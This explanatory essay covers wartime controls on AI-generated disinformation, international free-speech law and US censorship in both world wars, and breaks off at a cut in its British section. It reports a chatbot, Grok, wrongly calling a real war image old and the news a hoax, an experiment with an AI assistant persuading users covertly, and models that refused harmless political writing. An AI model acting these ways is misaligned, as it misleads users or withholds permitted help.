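# When Crisis Controls on AI Disinformation Become State Censorship

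## Crisis content rules and what AI changes

A crisis content control is a rule or practice that restricts, labels or slows the spread of content because of a war, riot, disaster or similar emergency. Governments impose these controls through laws and orders, and online platforms write them into their own policies. The stated target is usually disinformation, which is false content spread to deceive, though many rules also cover misinformation, which is false content spread without that intent. Images, video and audio made or altered by AI have become a main reason for adopting such controls. An opposing worry, much older than AI, is that a government may keep its emergency powers and use them for ordinary political censorship.

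Two pictures from the 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran show how hard it is to write a rule that catches only fakes. On 28 February, the first day of the war, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Iranian authorities put the dead at around 170, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. An image of people leaning over body bags then spread widely online, with claims that it showed parents burying the children. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that the image was fake. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics specialist the charity consulted, noticed that several of the shrouds carried identical portraits. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find said it had shared the picture "symbolically", to reflect the scale of the tragedy.

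Days after the strike, the foreign minister of Iran shared a photograph that showed small new graves dug in rows. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called that picture AI-generated too, but it was authentic, as Alimardani and Rigot (2026) recount in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*. The picture was also embarrassing to Washington. By July, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, according to the Associated Press' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026).

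Suppose a government had banned "false or unverified" images of war casualties for as long as the fighting lasted. The body-bag image would break that rule. The photograph of the graves arguably would have broken it too in the first days, because fact-checkers had not finished their work and many people were already calling it fake. An official who wanted the photograph removed would only have to act before the fact-checkers finished. Some governments do not even require content to be false. In March 2026, prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates grouped people who had posted authentic clips of missile interceptions with people who had posted AI-made explosions, treating both as misleading content, according to the state news agency WAM's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026).

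### The range of measures

Crisis controls range from a note under a post to a prison sentence. The table lists them from mildest to harshest and ends with a measure that applies before a post exists.

| Measure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Correction | A platform, fact-checker or ministry publishes a rebuttal, sometimes attached to the post. The post stays up. |
| Label | A notice tells viewers that an AI system made or altered the content, or that people dispute it. |
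| Demotion | The platform shows the post to fewer people without removing it. |
| Removal | The platform deletes the post, under its own rules or after a takedown order, which is an official demand to remove it. |
| Blocking | An authority or platform makes a post, account or whole site unavailable in one country. |
| Prosecution | The state charges the person who made or shared the content. |
| Limits on generation | An AI developer trains or instructs its model to refuse the request. |

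The mild measures are often weak. *The first AI war*, an analysis by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, describes a false post that stayed online after a Persian-language fact-checker had debunked it and X had attached a Community Note, a correction written by users. The law can also require labels. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, those who deploy systems that generate deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes an exception for evidently artistic or satirical content. Platforms can also withhold payments. In March 2026 X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated war videos without disclosing that they were AI-generated, according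 to AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026).

Milder measures can be harder to challenge than severe ones. Someone who is prosecuted is charged and can, at least on paper, contest the charge in court. A platform may demote a post without any sign the author can see, which leaves the author nothing to appeal. When an AI model refuses a request, there is even less to challenge, because there is no post and no order. Some platforms allow outside review of their decisions, as Meta did when its Oversight Board ruled on a video of Haifa, but someone must first notice that the platform acted.

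### The three-part test and derogation

The main legal yardstick is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most states have joined. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. Article 19(3) lets a state limit that freedom if the limit passes what lawyers call the three-part test:

- **Legality.** A law must provide for the limit, and must be clear enough for people to know in advance what they may not publish.
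- **Legitimate aim.** The limit must serve one of the aims on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The limit must actually help to achieve that aim, and no milder measure would do the job.

The list does not include falsity, so a state that wants to suppress a false post has to connect it to one of the listed harms. A fabricated evacuation alert that sends people onto a road under bombardment threatens public order and lives. A fake cure threatens public health. A false claim about who won a battle may threaten only the government's military reputation, which the list does not protect. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, similarly stated in its General Comment 34 of 2011 that the Covenant does not permit a general ban on erroneous opinions or incorrect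 interpretations of past events.

Truth is not a complete defence. Accurate live footage of an air-defence battery may help an enemy aim, and a narrow, temporary ban on such footage could pass the test. The Emirati prosecutors gave this reason for pursuing people who had posted authentic clips. They also objected that the clips might cause anxiety, which is much harder to fit under national security. Of the two Minab pictures, the graves photograph falls under no listed aim, since preventing embarrassment is not one. The body-bag image misrepresents a burial that followed a real strike, but a label would deal with most of the deception, so removal is hard to justify and prosecution harder.

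Vague offences fail the test of legality, so there is no need to assess harm. According to *Criminalizing Truth* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2026), a 2020 amendment in Qatar punishes resharing "rumors" with up to five years in prison, which courts can double in wartime. A rumour may be true, and a person who reshares one usually cannot know how an official will later classify it.

Article 4 of the treaty allows derogation, a formal and temporary suspension of some rights, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation and the state has officially proclaimed it. The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and when the suspension ends. Some rights, such as freedom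 from torture, can never be suspended. Freedom of expression can, but only as far as strictly necessary. In Amnesty International's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts*, the organization's Heba Morayef accepted that governments may act against misinformation and may derogate in armed conflict, but argued that blanket restrictions and sweeping criminal penalties still fail the standard.

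Derogation at least leaves a public record of when it began and ended. A government can also restrict speech in wartime without derogating, by relying on the ordinary exceptions in Article 19(3), and it then has no duty under Article 4 to report an end date.

A serious objection to the test is that it considers one restriction and one harm at a time, while the damage from AI-generated content may come from its volume. Ten thousand fake explosion videos may make it impossible for people to find out whether their own street is on fire, even though no single video causes a panic. But this objection supports measures that address such content in bulk, such as labels, demotion and cutting off payment. It gives little support to jailing someone who posted one of the videos.

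Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current First Amendment doctrine protects AI-generated political falsehoods, and that laws telling platforms how to moderate are likely unconstitutional because courts treat moderation as the platform's own editorial judgment. Mei regards this as a failure of the doctrine. Under this doctrine, American courts would probably strike down much of what other democracies do by statute.

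### What AI changes

False war footage existed before AI, which has mostly made it easier to produce. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* points out that misinformation in earlier conflicts, including the first phase of the war between Israel and Hamas, relied more on real footage that people recycled or miscaptioned. Fact-checkers can debunk a recycled clip by finding the original, but a generated clip has no original. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Queensland, told BBC Verify that minutes are now enough for work that once needed professional video production. Accounts can also earn money from these clips. Graham estimates that X pays eight to twelve dollars per million verified impressions, which is not much for one video but adds up for an account that posts generated clips all day.

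Speed matters as much as volume. Iranian drones and missiles struck the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain on the first day of the war, and BBC Verify confirmed several real videos of the attack. By the next day, a fabricated satellite photograph that appeared to show extensive damage to the base was spreading, and the state-linked *Tehran Times* had shared it. Its maker had apparently altered a public satellite image from February 2025, since three parked vehicles were in exactly the same places in both. A censor who has to act quickly on both the real videos and the fake photograph has a strong incentive to remove them all.

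AI also gives people a new way to deny authentic evidence. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, someone confronted with real evidence can benefit by calling it fake, which the legal scholars Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials, where a commander shown a video of an unlawful order may answer that somebody cloned the voice. Even if the judges don't believe this, responding to it can take the other side time and effort. The graves at Minab are an example from outside the courtroom. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* describes another. When users asked X's chatbot Grok about a real image of the destroyed school, it kept answering for hours that the image was old, and it called the news reports a hoax.

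How well such denials work is less certain. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan in which the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as an AI fake. Most people who responded rejected his claim because they thought AI could not yet produce the recording's insider jokes and local jargon. As models improve, such details become weaker evidence that a recording is authentic.

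The liar's dividend grows when the person making the denial also has the power to remove content. Others can dispute an ordinary politician's claim that a recording is fake, but a minister who can order the removal of "synthetic content" can make the same claim and have the recording taken down.

Finally, AI reduces the labor that censorship requires. A human censor who spends thirty seconds on each post gets through roughly a thousand in a working day, so a million posts a week would need about two hundred full-time readers. Software now routinely does this kind of reading. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) describes a research pipeline for studying foreign influence campaigns that takes in about a million items a week from outlets linked to Russia, China and Iran. Language models rate how harmful each new claim would be if many people believed it, and check it against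 an approved list of mainstream news sites and fact-checkers. The system deletes nothing, but a government that used similar software on its own citizens, and put its state news agency on the approved list, would have most of what it needs to automate censorship.

Models can also have built-in political filters. Quelle and colleagues asked models to write posts containing factually grounded claims critical of China. With one exception, the Chinese-developed models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with comparable harmless claims. The study tested what models will write, so it is only indirect evidence of what a state system would delete, but it shows that a model can filter claims by political sensitivity regardless of their accuracy.

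### Reach, persuasion and harm

Arguments for emergency controls usually start with large view counts. The largest for this war come from *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. ISD traced two coordinated networks on X, 41 accounts in all, by comparing their account data and reposting patterns. Their posts drew more than a billion views in the first month of the war. One AI-generated video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv passed 11 million. BBC Verify counted hundreds of millions of views for AI-generated videos and satellite images, including tens of millions for a clip of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames.

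These figures count how often posts appeared on a screen, and one person can account for many views. The billion views include everything the two networks posted, much of which was not made with AI. For example, the larger network's most viewed post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. ISD concluded that the networks aimed more to entertain their audience than to deceive it.

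Experiments on persuasion come closer to measuring an effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. In one comparison, some participants watched a short video of a human advocate arguing for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and others chatted with an AI model that argued the same side. Relative to a placebo group, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chat by 20.3. The researchers measured support immediately afterwards, among paid participants.

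That setting matters a great deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first kept the ordinary assistant. In the second, the assistant covertly argued against the participant's view on universal basic income whenever the conversation gave it an opportunity. The third kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

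| Treatment | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The stealth arguments mostly did not reach people. Even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to steer people toward economics, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the group. AI can persuade people who sit down for a persuasive conversation, but few people do that in ordinary life. Neither experiment tested fabricated war footage, which appears in people's feeds without their seeking it and may do its damage by frightening them within an hour, without lasting changes in their opinions.

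AI models differ widely in how willing they are to help a propagandist. Quelle and colleagues gave 17 models claims taken from real Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns, leaving out those that a fact-check had found true, and asked for social media posts supporting them. They scored each model's "integrity", the share of responses that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. Scores ran from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The Ministral models made the claim worse in more than 60% of responses, by inventing details. A legal duty on developers to refuse such requests would affect the low-scoring models, but it could also limit harmless political writing. Many of the safer models scored well partly because they avoided writing political content in general, including harmless claims.

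Evidence of harm outside the laboratory is thinner. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 Full Fact articles on content that AI had, or might have, produced. They judged that 46 of the items had real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people had believed the claim and in 19 because the subject was trivial. These are judgements of potential harm. Because fact-checkers had already selected these items as worth checking, the share of harmless material among all AI fakes is probably higher.

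The most convincing case for urgent controls is limited to fake emergency alerts and official messages. Alimardani and Rigot describe how, during the strikes on Iran in June 2025, AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside real ones, and people had to guess whether a warning meant that bombs were coming. Nobody has quantified the harm, but a false alert could lead directly to injury. A rule against counterfeit emergency alerts would easily meet the three-part test, but most wartime rules on false content are far broader.

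### Two signs of entrenchment

Entrenchment occurs when an emergency power over speech stops being an emergency power. One sign is that the power, offence or institution outlives the emergency that justified it. The clearest protection is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Without one, the law stays in force until someone repeals it, and theories of emergency power differ on why governments so seldom do. In March 2026, for example, Kuwait made it a crime to publish "false rumours" about military bodies, with up to ten years in prison, and the end of the war will not by itself repeal the offence. The European duty to label deepfakes also has no end date, but it is not a case of entrenchment, because legislators adopted it as an ordinary rule and never tied it to a particular crisis.

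The other sign is that officials use the power against lawful criticism. This can happen on the first day of an emergency, and a sunset clause does not prevent it. Whether criticism is lawful has to be judged by the three-part test rather than domestic law, because a government that has outlawed criticism can truthfully report that it prosecutes only unlawful speech. Kuwait held the journalist Ahmed Shihab-Eldin for 52 days and tried him on charges that included spreading false information. According to Amnesty International, he had only reposted images that international news organisations had already published.

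The two signs can appear separately. A government may use a power against its critics throughout a war and then let it expire on schedule. Another may keep an offence in law for decades without prosecuting anyone, and a later government can then enforce it without seeking parliamentary approval.

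## The United States in two world wars

The United States controlled war news twice within three decades, under the same Constitution and some of the same statutes. In 1917 and 1918 the federal government jailed people for what they said about the war. From 1942 to 1945 it mostly asked editors to leave certain facts out of their papers, and nearly all agreed. Michael Sweeney, whose *Secrets of Victory* (2001) is the fullest history of the second system, considers it a success. His verdict holds up well for what the censors asked of editors, but less well for what other parts of the government did at the same time, sometimes with powers left over from 1917.

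| | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Declaration of war on Germany, April 1917 | Attack on Pearl Harbor, December 1941 |
| Who decided | The Postmaster General, prosecutors and courts; a publicity committee for the voluntary press rules | A civilian Office of Censorship; the army and navy in combat zones |
| Content covered | Military news, false statements about the war and, from 1918, "disloyal" language | Mainly a list of military facts |
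| Route of appeal | The courts, which usually deferred to the Post Office | The Office itself, which could overrule most other officials |
| End | Wilson abolished the committee in August 1919; Congress repealed the Sedition Act in March 1921 | The press codes ended in August 1945 and the Office closed that November |
| What remained | The Espionage Act and the Post Office's power over mailing permits | The 1917 act and a growing system of official secrets |

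### George Creel's committee

President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, a week after Congress declared war, and put the journalist George Creel in charge. The Committee released government news, sustained morale and ran voluntary press censorship, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. In the Committee's final report (1919), Creel told Wilson that its primary purpose had been to drive home "the absolute justice of America's cause". He recruited film actors, artists and thousands of volunteer speakers called four-minute men, after the length of their talks.

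The censorship side was weaker. Creel's staff gave newspapers a list of subjects to avoid, such as troop movements, but could not punish an editor who ignored it. Sweeney recounts one breach that angered Creel. The Committee had asked the press to print nothing about four groups of troop transports until all had reached France, but the Associated Press announced the first arrival while the other three were still at sea. Creel later gave conflicting accounts of how often this happened, counting two or three deliberate violations in one and complaining of "many bold and open breaches" in another.

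In October 1917 Wilson added a Censorship Board to oversee the censorship of mail, cables and other messages crossing the border. Its members represented the army, the navy, the Post Office, the War Trade Board and Creel's committee, so the government's chief publicist had a say in which messages could leave the country. Byron Price, who ran censorship in the Second World War, thought that propaganda had compromised Creel's work as a censor.

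### The Espionage and Sedition Acts

Coercion came from elsewhere in the government. The Espionage Act of June 1917 dealt partly with spying, but one section also applied to ordinary speech. In wartime, it punished making false statements with intent to interfere with the armed forces, causing or attempting to cause disloyalty in the ranks, and obstructing recruitment, with sentences of up to twenty years. The Sedition Act of May 1918 extended this section to "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the flag or the armed forces. For that offence, prosecutors did not have to show that the words could affect recruitment. The government prosecuted roughly 2,000 people under the two acts and convicted about 1,000.

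The ban on false statements is the closest American precedent for recent laws against false war news. In *Pierce v. United States* (1920), the Supreme Court let the government apply it to opinions. Socialists in Albany, New York, had handed out a pamphlet claiming that the country had gone to war to protect the banker J. P. Morgan's loans to the Allies. The majority held that a jury could find this claim false because Wilson and Congress had publicly stated the reasons for the war, which made the government's own explanation evidence against a rival one. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the causes of a war are a matter of opinion, on which even historians disagree.

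The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 also required foreign-language newspapers to give the local postmaster translations of anything they printed about the government or the war. Sweeney describes the elderly editor of a German-language paper in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, who criticized the army's smallpox vaccination programme without filing a translation. Despite evidence that he was senile, a court sentenced him to a year in the federal prison at Leavenworth, where he died.

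### *The Masses* and the mailing permit

The Post Office could close a magazine without convicting anyone. The Espionage Act of 1917 let it refuse to carry any publication that violated the act. Under an older rule, periodicals qualified for a cheap second-class postage rate only if they appeared at regular intervals. Postmaster General Albert Burleson could therefore hold back a single issue, rule that the publication no longer appeared regularly, and cancel its permit. Few publishers could survive at the higher rates. By Sweeney's account, Burleson used the act against about 75 newspapers, 45 of them socialist. Many kept their permits by agreeing to stop commenting on the war.

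In July 1917, New York's postmaster refused to mail the August issue of *The Masses*, a socialist monthly edited there by Max Eastman. Officials objected to four cartoons and several texts, including a poem praising Emma Goldman and Alexander Berkman, two anarchists who had just been convicted of conspiring against the draft. The magazine sued, and Judge Learned Hand ordered the Post Office to carry the issue.

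Hand read the statute narrowly. He reasoned that the ban on false statements applied to statements of fact that the speaker knew to be untrue, and that the magazine's attacks on the war were opinions its editors plainly held. He read the ban on causing insubordination as applying to people who urged others to break the law. Harsh criticism might well make soldiers less willing to fight, but Hand did not believe Congress had meant to outlaw everything that tended to do so, since almost any attack on government policy could have that tendency.

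An appeals judge suspended Hand's order in August. In November the appeals court reversed it, holding that the Postmaster General's decision should stand unless it was clearly wrong. Meanwhile the Post Office had cancelled the magazine's second-class permit, saying that *The Masses* had missed its August mailing and so no longer came out regularly. The magazine folded at the end of the year.

Prosecutors then charged Eastman and several colleagues with conspiring to obstruct recruitment. Two juries heard the charges in 1918, but neither could agree on a verdict, and the government dropped the case. The juries kept the editors out of prison, but no jury ever considered the mailing ban, which had already forced the magazine to close.

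### What ended after the armistice

Creel's committee stopped its domestic work after the armistice of 11 November 1918 and its foreign work in June 1919. Wilson formally abolished it on 21 August 1919.

The prosecutions lasted longer. The socialist leader Eugene Debs received a ten-year sentence for a speech in Canton, Ohio, in June 1918. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction in March 1919, and he entered prison the next month, five months after the fighting ended. He ran for president from his cell in 1920 and won more than 900,000 votes. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in March 1921, but Debs stayed in prison until President Warren Harding released him that December. The government did not release the last of the wartime prisoners until 1923.

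The repeal removed only the 1918 amendment. The 1917 act stayed in force, including its ban on false statements, which still applies whenever the country is at war. Also in March 1921, the Supreme Court ruled against the socialist *Milwaukee Leader* and upheld Burleson's power to cancel mailing permits. Today prosecutors use other sections of the Espionage Act, mostly against people who disclose secrets. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War to the press in 1971, was a famous early target.

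Most of the 1918 speech cases would fail now, because since 1969 the Supreme Court has protected political advocacy unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. That protection came from judges, and Congress has never let the offence lapse.

### How the Office of Censorship worked

On 18 December 1941, eleven days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Congress authorized President Franklin Roosevelt to censor messages crossing the border. The next day, Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship under Byron Price, the executive news editor of the Associated Press. The law did not cover newspapers and radio stations inside the country. In a January 1942 letter, Roosevelt gave Price only the job of coordinating their voluntary efforts.

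Roosevelt did not quite accept this limit. According to Sweeney, Attorney General Francis Biddle warned Price that the president seemed to think he had some mandatory power over the press, even though Biddle had told Roosevelt he had none. A day and a half later, Roosevelt's press secretary relayed an instruction for Price to "order" the *New York Times* not to report Winston Churchill's upcoming visit. Price telephoned the paper, and its editors said they had no immediate plans to publish.

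On 15 January 1942 the Office issued a five-page code for the press and a seven-page code for radio. The press code asked editors to withhold details about troops, ships, planes, fortifications, war production, the weather and the president's movements, along with revealing photographs and maps. Radio stations also had to drop unscripted programmes that let the public speak, in case a spy used the microphone to send a coded message.

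An editor unsure whether to print a story was supposed to check it against the code and ask whether the enemy would want the information. If he was still unsure, he could telephone the Office's Press Division at any hour. By the end of 1942 the division was receiving fifty to sixty inquiries a day. The censors might ask him to drop the story or cut a detail, or say they had no objection. He could also look for an official willing to release the information. The code called such an official an "appropriate authority", and his consent overrode the code. This made somebody answerable for each disclosure, but it also let officials bury an embarrassing story by refusing to release it.

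When a paper printed something it should have withheld, the Office sent the editor a confidential letter. It could not fine anyone or close a newspaper. It could name an offender in public, which it did just once, after the *Philadelphia Daily News* revealed a secret visit by the Soviet foreign minister in 1942. In serious cases, it could ask the Justice Department to consider charges under the Espionage Act.

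Forty editors and publishers, whom Price called "missionaries", explained the code to smaller papers in their regions. In October 1942, while the navy was still keeping the sinking of the aircraft carrier *Wasp* secret, a weekly in Tell City, Indiana, published an interview with two sailors who had survived it. The Office asked the missionary for Indiana to contact nearby editors. At least four daily papers already knew of the story, and none reprinted it.

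Editors could also complain about other officials, and Price had authority to tell editors to ignore any request that went beyond the code, unless it came from the president. In December 1942 the Associated Press told its clients that the army had approved a story about an officer's arrest for sedition on condition that the headline was only one column wide. Price cancelled the condition. He acted more broadly in late 1943, when *Time* reported his criticism of "a miscellany of volunteer firemen" who were censoring news without authority. The magazine had recently described how a government corporation held up a *Tulsa Tribune* story about coal mining for five months. Price relaxed the codes at the same time and announced that his Office would act as an appropriate authority, so an agency could no longer block a story by staying silent.

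### Keeping propaganda in another office

In March 1942 White House aides drafted a plan for a central war information agency and suggested that Price run it alongside the Office of Censorship. He refused, arguing that a combined office would repeat the mistake of the Creel committee. Roosevelt created the Office of War Information that June and gave it to Elmer Davis, a radio newsman. The new office distributed government news at home and propaganda abroad. In a joint interview with the *New York Times*, Davis said his staff gave journalists material it hoped they would print, and Price said his staff told them what they could not print.

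The two agencies put the boundary in writing in November 1942. The censors promised not to suggest themes that would help the war effort, and the Office of War Information recognized Price's office as the only censor of the domestic media. The Office of War Information then tried to suppress an article in *She*, a small New York magazine, about American women's attitudes to Jews. The article quoted antisemitic remarks that German propagandists might have used, but it contained no military information, and the code gave the censors no grounds to object. The first agreement had proved inadequate, and the agencies signed a second in April 1943.

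The separation made it easier to keep the code narrow. Davis's staff had to worry about morale, so any depressing story could look like a threat. Price's staff only had to judge whether a story gave the enemy useful information. President Harry Truman closed the Office of War Information in September 1945, and the State Department took over its foreign work.

### Compliance and closure

Sweeney's best-known finding is that no print journalist, and only one radio journalist, deliberately broke the code after learning of it and understanding its purpose. There were still thousands of violations, many by reporters who had never read the code, and about half of all violations concerned the weather. Much of the evidence comes from the Office's own files, but they are detailed and show cooperation even from the *Chicago Tribune*, a bitter opponent of Roosevelt, which submitted more stories for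 review from April to June 1942 than any other newspaper.

Cooperation came closest to breaking down over secrecy about naval losses. By July 1942, officials had announced only some of the sinkings of American merchant ships in the Atlantic, and many journalists suspected a cover-up. In October, the publisher of the *New York Times* let Price know that the paper might deliberately break the code. Price and Davis went to Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the navy, and Price warned him that excessive secrecy could destroy the voluntary system. King agreed to release more, and Price heard no further threats. The code gave editors some leverage because the navy needed their consent.

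Price also turned down a far larger power. In May 1942 Biddle advised him that the law on cross-border messages let him control every commercial radio station in the country, because foreigners could hear their broadcasts. Price told his advisory board that a government that took over the stations would never return them to private hands. The board backed him and decided to keep Biddle's opinion secret. In his notes, Price called the opinion a "club in the closet". Broadcasters did not know about it, but they knew that the Federal Communications Commission could take away their licences.

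Voluntary press censorship ended within a day of Japan's surrender in August 1945. Truman's order, in the Truman Library's *Termination of the Office of Censorship* (1945), gave the Office until 15 November to wind up its affairs. The law did not require this, because it authorized censorship of international messages "during the present war", and the legal state of war with Germany lasted until 1951. The Office closed early because Price and Truman wanted it to. Another president might have kept it open, which is an argument for fixed expiry dates.

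There were also practical reasons to end wartime censorship. A 1944 paper in the State Department's published records predicted that American business travellers would not tolerate searches of their papers once Europe was at peace, and that censoring mail and cables would achieve much less without such searches. Official secrecy outlasted the war in the form of classification. Roosevelt had claimed presidential control over the classification of military documents in 1940, and Truman extended classification to civilian agencies in 1951.

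### Compulsion outside the codes

Only a small part of the Office's work relied on voluntary cooperation. Most of its 13,500 employees worked on mail and cables, while the press and broadcasting divisions had sixteen people each at the end of 1942, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Roosevelt's order, quoted in the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*, gave Price power over international communications "in his absolute discretion". Censors opened letters, listened to telephone calls and stopped messages, though neither the sender nor the recipient had agreed to any code.

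Price sometimes used this power to influence what Americans saw at home. Early in 1942 the producers of the newsreel series *The March of Time* planned to show an American tanker sinking. The navy objected, and Price worried that the footage would discourage men from enlisting. He threatened to refuse the film an export licence, and the producers cut the scene. This fit poorly with the principles of his own code, because he was concerned about the effect on American audiences. The government could also restrict some opinion at the border. The article in *She* was safe from censorship inside the United States, but censors could seize copies addressed to readers abroad.

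Hawaii had no voluntary system. The territory's governor declared martial law on the day of the attack, and within a week the authorities had imposed licensing and censorship on the islands' newspapers and radio stations. Martial law lasted until October 1944, long after any serious threat of invasion had passed. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that the army had unlawfully tried civilians there before military tribunals. On the mainland in December 1941, a policy committee formed by FBI director J. Edgar Hoover urged an end to Japanese-language broadcasts. The three stations that carried them complied, and Japanese stayed off the air for the rest of the war. German and Italian programmes continued under monitoring.

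In April 1943 the Office asked two Black news organizations, the *Chicago Defender* and the Associated Negro Press, to print almost nothing about the long-awaited overseas departure of the first squadron of Tuskegee Airmen, who were Black military pilots. The request followed the general rule on troop movements, but it affected Black papers most because this was one of their biggest stories of the war. Sweeney found that Black papers broke the code no more often than other papers, and that the censors made only one major complaint against them.

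The heavier pressure came from outside Price's office. Many Black newspapers supported the "Double V" campaign, which called for victory over fascism abroad and racism at home. Hoover wanted Espionage Act prosecutions, FBI agents visited editors, and some army commanders kept Black papers off their bases. John Sengstacke, the *Defender*'s publisher, met Biddle in June 1942 and left with the understanding that there would be no indictments. The papers kept publishing and criticizing segregation. It is hard to know how much the investigations led them to tone down their criticism, since an editor's decision to drop a sentence rarely leaves a record.

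Biddle was less protective of the far right. Under pressure from Roosevelt, he called a meeting in April 1942 about *Social Justice*, the antisemitic magazine of the radio priest Charles Coughlin. Price and his deputy John Sorrells attended. Biddle then asked the Post Office to stop carrying the magazine under the Espionage Act, the same law that Burleson had used against *The Masses*. Coughlin wanted to testify at the permit hearing, but an intermediary of Biddle's spoke to the archbishop of Detroit, who told Coughlin to choose between the priesthood and his publishing. The magazine closed. In all, six publications lost their mailing permits during the war, and two, including the socialist weekly *The Militant*, later got them back. The permit power had remained in law after the first war, so officials needed no new legislation to use it in the second.

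Six publications is still far fewer than 75. The Espionage Act also worked poorly against the mainstream press. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the strength of the Japanese fleet before the battle of Midway, which implied that Americans were reading Japanese codes. The press code did not cover enemy ships in enemy waters, so the story did not break it, but Roosevelt wanted the paper prosecuted anyway. When the special prosecutor suggested a tighter code, Price replied that this might mean "crossing the bridge from voluntary to involuntary censorship". The navy refused to reveal secrets to the grand jury, which declined to indict. In 1944 the Supreme Court overturned the Espionage Act conviction of a man who had mailed racist, anti-British pamphlets to army officers, because the government had not proved that he meant to cause disloyalty in the ranks.

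Public opinion helps to explain why the second system needed so little force. Pearl Harbor had silenced much of the opposition to the war before Price took office. Summers (1942), in *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio*, described a country willing "to accept any sacrifice if it will help win the war", and wrote that the public's understanding of total war had "forced" newspapers and stations to comply with the voluntary programme. Wilson had faced a more divided country. Many Americans were indifferent to the European war in 1917, and some eight million were of German origin.

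It is therefore hard to say how much of the compliance was due to Price. His methods probably kept hostile publishers in the system when the government tested their patience, as the navy did in 1942. They would have had much less effect on editors who opposed the war itself, and the few who did had to deal with Biddle and the Post Office. A government fighting an unpopular war could copy Price's code without getting the same cooperation.

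### Military facts and disloyal opinions

In March 1942 the *Kansas City Journal* published twenty stories about a Japanese air raid that had left the city in ruins. The paper had invented the raid as a warning that "it could happen here any day". The Office of Censorship sent a letter of complaint about the true details in the stories, not the fabrication. Sorrells objected that the stories revealed to saboteurs that the city stored much of the nation's food, built bombers, and had unguarded water and gas supplies. The codes had no rule against false news. Sweeney thought that accuracy was often too difficult to judge, and that demanding it would have destroyed a system that relied on cooperation.

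The codes also did not cover opinion. In April 1942 Archibald MacLeish, who headed one of the government's information offices, suggested adding a clause on criticism. Sorrells answered that nothing would be more likely to destroy voluntary censorship. Papers Past's *Must Be Limited*, a newspaper dispatch from December 1945, reports that Price took the same position in his final report, where he warned that under the existing form of government, the government could never restrain editorial opinion and criticism, and ought not to.

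Even a list of specific facts to withhold can cover too much. In March 1942, the rule on weather kept radio stations in Memphis from discussing deadly tornadoes. The Office then began to allow emergency bulletins with its approval. The clause on the president's movements protected Roosevelt from assassins, but he also used it to hide private weekends, and perhaps his failing health before the 1944 election. Price wrote privately that Roosevelt had "greatly abused" the press's cooperation.

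Even so, most items on such a list lose their value when the fighting stops. A troopship's sailing date is useless to an enemy who has surrendered, so a censor has little justification for continuing to suppress it. Disloyal opinions do not go out of date in this way, because people criticize their government in peacetime too. The Sedition Act applied only in wartime, but a year after the armistice Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer was asking Congress for a peacetime sedition law. Congress considered several bills and passed none.

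## Britain's Ministry of Information and wartime press controls

In September 1939, Britain set up the Ministry of Information to issue official news and propaganda, and also put it in charge of press censorship. Byron Price kept those two jobs apart in Washington. The Ministry soon began to monitor public morale too. Its censors mostly kept to military secrets, as Price's did. The more serious threats to free speech came from Defence Regulations, which ministers could issue under an emergency law of August 1939 and which overrode ordinary statutes.

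| Control and trigger | Who decided | Content covered | Route of challenge | End, and what remained |
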